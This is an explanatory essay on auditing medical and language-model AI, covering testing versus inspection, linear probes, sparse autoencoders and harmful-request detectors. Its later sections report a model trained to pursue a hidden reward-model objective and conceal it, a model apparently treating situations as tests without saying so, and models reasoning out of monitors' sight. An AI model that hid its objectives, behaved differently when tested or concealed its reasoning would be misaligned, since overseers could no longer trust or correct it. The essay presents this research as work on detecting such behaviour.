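Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model helps patients only if doctors follow it. Experts often stop using a program after seeing it make even small mistakes, and they are more likely to reject one they can't understand. Suppose a black box is right about 90% of patients, a readable model about 87%, and doctors alone about 75%. If doctors follow the black box for 60% of patients and the readable model for 90%, they will be right about 84% of patients with the first and 85.8% with the second. This assumes they are equally good at knowing when to follow each model. Hatherley and colleagues therefore apply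 London's phrase to the opposing view, arguing that insisting on the more accurate black box may itself be a lethal prejudice.

Experiments could test whether doctors really behave this way. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. Patients may care less about interpretability than doctors do. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields.

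The objection about doctors' behaviour is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures, but it also supports randomised trials, which test doctors and the model together. London had moved in this direction by 2023, when McCradden, London and colleagues wrote that developers should evaluate a tool together with the practices around it. In one sepsis project they describe, the tool's success depended heavily on nurses who urged other staff to respond to its outputs.

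Holm accepts that validation can be enough, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example Holm takes from other philosophers, a black box recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. She may also care about things the system doesn't consider, such as an activity she would have to give up.

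The patient needs more than a recommendation, but reading the model might not give her what she needs. A list of weights would show which facts about her affected the output, but not what would happen to her under each treatment. Well-tested estimates of survival and side effects for each option would help her more. She would not learn from them why the options differ, but doctors often can't explain that for established treatments either.

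Cinà and colleagues argue that hospitals don't have to choose between testing and explanation, because they should test models thoroughly in any case. Trials are slow and expensive and often enroll patients unlike those in ordinary practice, so it makes sense to discard medically implausible models beforehand. London's own figures support some screening, since about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. But London could answer that plausibility is a poor filter, because radical mastectomy seemed plausible too.

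Inspection, like testing, depends on what people think to look for, and the 1990s pneumonia team may have missed the chest pain pattern for that reason. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* also warns that doctors seem less able to spot a model's major errors when the model emphasises explainability.

Inspection has one remaining advantage over testing. An expert can look at all 56 terms of the later pneumonia model in an afternoon, but nobody can run every possible test on a black box. The expert may still overlook a fault, but will reach the asthma graph without having to suspect asthma in advance. This advantage shrinks as a model grows. With 4,000 inputs, an expert would have to choose which terms to look at, much as a tester chooses which tests to run.

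### Testing and inspection compared

In the table below, inspection includes reading a model's documentation as well as its formula.

| Problem | Tests that can reveal it | Cost and limits of testing | Inspection that can reveal it | Cost and limits of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Compare outputs with a second outcome, such as illness instead of cost, or run a randomised trial | Second outcomes need extra data, and trials may need thousands of patients. Both miss harms that nobody measures. | Ask which label the developers used and what decision the model is for | Costs very little if the owner answers. A proxy may look sensible, and its label doesn't show how much harm it does. |
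| Unrepresentative cases | Outside validation, subgroup reports, silent trials and monitoring | Each new site needs labelled cases. Small groups and later changes are easy to miss. | Compare the training patients with local ones, and look for inputs that depend on local habits, such as antibiotic orders | Takes some expert time. It can't show how far accuracy will fall, and the records may omit important differences. |
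| Reliance on a shortcut | Use cases where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, or edit the suspected feature | Editing is cheap once someone suspects a feature. Shortcuts that work at every test site stay hidden. | Read the rules, weights or graphs of an interpretable model | Needs a readable model and an expert in the subject. A shortcut may look sensible or be spread over hundreds of inputs. |

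Asking about the label and the training patients takes little effort, so it should come before any expensive test. The answers can also show which tests are worth running.

Testing matters most when the problem lies outside the model, either in the patients it is used on or in how staff respond to it. A short question may be enough to raise the suspicion that a model predicts the wrong target, but measuring the harm still takes outcome data. Inspecting the model is most useful for finding shortcuts, because testers otherwise have to guess which feature to change.

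Many of the worst shortcuts described earlier were in models that classify images. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu note that simple, understandable models are difficult to build for images and text. An auditor who wants to inspect an image or text model usually has to study the inside of a neural network.

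## Whether the inside of a large neural network can be read

Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with models that people can read, but nobody has built a small, readable model that matches a large language model. Large language models are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The most readable alternative is a table of how often each word follows each other word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table would have 2.5 billion entries, and its sentences would soon stop making sense because it considers only the previous word. A neural network can use all the preceding text, but nobody can follow its calculation by hand. Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model from Google, has about nine billion parameters. Reading one per second would take about 285 years, and a single parameter means very little by itself.

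The remaining option is to study the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. LIME and similar methods instead fit a second model to a black box's outputs, and that model can match them for the wrong reasons. The internal numbers are part of the network's own calculation, but people still have to work out what they represent.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

An activation is a number that a network computes for a particular input, unlike a parameter, which stays the same once training is over. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations, often thousands long, for each word or part of a word.

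A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that someone trains to predict something about the input. Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The simplest probe uses the difference between the averages, (3, −1), as its weights:

score = 3 × first activation − second activation

The average harmful request scores 11 and the average harmless one scores 1, so a developer might set the threshold halfway between them, at 6. A new request with activations (3, 2) scores 7, so the probe flags it.

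A probe can learn a shortcut just as any other classifier can. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained probes to recognise true statements, and others then found that the probes failed on simple negations. Such a probe might accept "Paris is in France" but reject "Paris is not in Spain". The probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

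To train a probe, someone has to decide what to look for and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations, x, from a few items in a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point. Each v is a feature, meaning a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training minimises

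(distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero. Suppose the activations are (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three of the first feature plus four of the second rebuild the activations exactly, with a total strength of seven. Five of the third feature do the same with a total strength of five, so training favours that solution. People then look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and try to say what it represents.

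Researchers use these features because single neurons, the individual entries in the list of activations, are often hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In a task about people's professions, the most influential features averaged 81.5 and the most influential neurons averaged 36.0.

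However, a sparse autoencoder is a second model, and it doesn't rebuild the activations perfectly. In that study, its errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. The problem of fidelity therefore also applies inside the network, since whatever the autoencoder misses remains unreadable.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata questions the need for a second model and argues that most neurons are understandable. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

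### Removing a shortcut from inside a classifier

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to repair a classifier that had learned a shortcut. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the probe on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

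Their repair method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's error would change if each feature's strength were zero, and list the features that matter most. There were 67.
2. Read the texts in which each of these features is strongest, and judge whether it has anything to do with the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. One responded to words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).
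3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the probe on the original biased data, with those features still at zero.

The table shows the results on the balanced test set. A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
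| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, but slightly less accurate for its weakest group. Using neurons instead of features worked poorly. The researchers could interpret hardly any neurons, and when they used the balanced data to choose 55 to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

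Ordinary held-out accuracy would have favoured the wrong classifier. Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns can be used to calculate accuracy for male professors and female nurses, the kinds of people in the training data. The original classifier was right about 99% of them, and about 24% of female professors and male nurses. After the repair and retraining, these figures were about 95% and 91%. A developer who could test only on male professors and female nurses would have seen accuracy fall by four points and might have rejected the repair.

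If balanced data are available, training on them is simpler and works just as well. SHIFT is more useful when nobody can collect such data, for example when every X-ray of a sick patient comes from one source and every X-ray of a healthy patient from another. But this was an easy case, because gender is a familiar concept with obvious words attached to it and the researchers who judged the features had planted the shortcut themselves. An auditor who didn't know about the shortcut might have kept some of the features the researchers removed.

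### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a more practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text added to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The team expected a probe that used only a few features to work better on unfamiliar data than a plain probe on all the activations, because it would be less likely to pick up shortcuts.

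The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they also turned harmful requests into harmless ones without removing the alarming words. For example, some training prompts asked only how many words a harmful request contained, and some test prompts asked the model to repeat the request in capital letters.

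The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 features were almost perfect on familiar data but noticeably worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had expected.

The autoencoder seems to have discarded useful information. When the team trained a plain probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the original ones, its AUROC was about 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would hardly have noticed the difference. Training the autoencoder further on conversations reduced the drop on unfamiliar data to 0.039.

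The features did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked because all the questions were in the harmless collection. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes, so the sparse autoencoder may have contributed to the plain probe's success. The team still decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

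Other research supports the finding that plain probes usually do at least as well as sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the autoencoders' results with simple methods, even for finding shortcuts in data. One such method, described by Smith and colleagues, is to look at the texts that a plain probe scores highest. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also points out that the promising earlier results, including SHIFT, each examined a single example, and that their comparisons varied in rigor. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, members of the team report that the autoencoders' apparent advantages repeatedly vanished once the team found a strong enough alternative.

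The same pattern appears with images. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on the original activations had an F1 of 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of sparse-autoencoder features. The linear classifier had more help from labels, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair.

Kenny Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results in *Position*, a 2026 paper on sparse autoencoders. They argue that the method may be worse for acting on known concepts but is especially good for discovering unknown ones. The question-mark feature, which nobody had been looking for, fits this argument. Discovery also suits an auditor's job better than a detection test does, although Kantamneni and colleagues' results show that a simpler method can sometimes make the same discovery.

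Later work casts doubt on how much the plain probe's near-perfect score means in practice. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained probes on 12 small language models and found an average AUROC of 0.982. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the probes caught 79.7% of harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At those rates, a probe would catch about 80 of the harmful requests but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

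A slightly different way of training the probes gave an AUROC of 0.975, which is almost as high, but caught only 70.6% of harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate. Llorente-Saguer also had to remove the punctuation at the end of every request, because the harmful requests used for training came from a collection in which every request ended with a full stop, while the harmless ones came from another in which most did not. A program that checked only the last character could have separated the two almost perfectly.

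These experiments also show that activations can provide information that a model's answers don't. Llorente-Saguer's probes worked just as well on versions of the models that other people had altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests. The answers alone wouldn't show whether such a model had failed to detect that a request was harmful or had detected it and answered anyway.

A probe may need retraining when a developer updates the model. Llorente-Saguer trained a probe on the original version of Gemma-3 and used it on the version that developers had trained to follow instructions. The probe caught 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for one trained on the newer version. Three other model families showed much smaller losses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise found that probes kept a similar AUROC on later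 versions of four families. But on an independent set of prompts, those probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probes performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled the length, but the probes also needed varied training data to work well across other changes, such as conversations with several turns. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. They add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway, and they worked best when combined with a language model that evaluates the text.

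Wider training data may not solve every problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders can fail on new combinations of concepts, even when each concept is familiar.

### An audit for a hidden objective

People can build a probe for harmful requests because they know what they want to detect. An auditor may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested auditors in this position in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

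The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to satisfy 47 of these preferences and not to reveal that it was doing so. It also began to satisfy the other five without being trained to. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of producing whatever reward models would score highly, not just 47 separate habits.

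Four teams who knew nothing about this training had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and did not find the objective.

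This is close to the experiment suggested earlier, in which some auditors can examine a model and others can only run it. But the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the parameters, so the result doesn't show how much reading the activations contributed. The invented documents were an unusually direct clue, and a real model's training data might contain nothing like them. Only one team was restricted this way, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

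Good behaviour on tests could not have settled whether the model had a hidden objective. A model that aims to help the user and one that aims for a high score both give helpful answers, and pass the test, whenever the scoring program rewards such answers. They behave differently only where the program scores answers wrongly, as with the chocolate, and a tester has to think of those cases. The disease rule and the scanner rule posed the same difficulty, because they scored equally well in the hospital where both worked. A language model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test.

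### Translating activations into text

Researchers have since found signs of that further difficulty in a model they had not deliberately made faulty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into sentences. One language model writes a description of a list of activations, and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

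The team used this tool to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it hadn't written that it was. The team checked its findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is some evidence that activations can help an auditor who has no revealing documents to search.

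The descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the training doesn't directly reward truth or clarity. The two models could come to use a phrase as a private code. The second model would still rebuild the activations correctly, but a person who took the phrase literally would draw the wrong conclusion. A description is therefore more useful as a lead to investigate than as proof of what the model was doing.

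The largest interpretability teams have moved towards practical tools of this kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from ambitious attempts to work out how whole networks function to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Such a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

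Reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to supervise it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice a problem. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

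Translating activations into text has proved more achievable than a full explanation, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools. But Lindsey writes that methods of inspecting activations still need improvement and evaluation, and that this work is more urgent as written reasoning gets harder to monitor. A warning from one of these monitors is a good reason to investigate a model, but a model that triggers no warning may still be unsafe.
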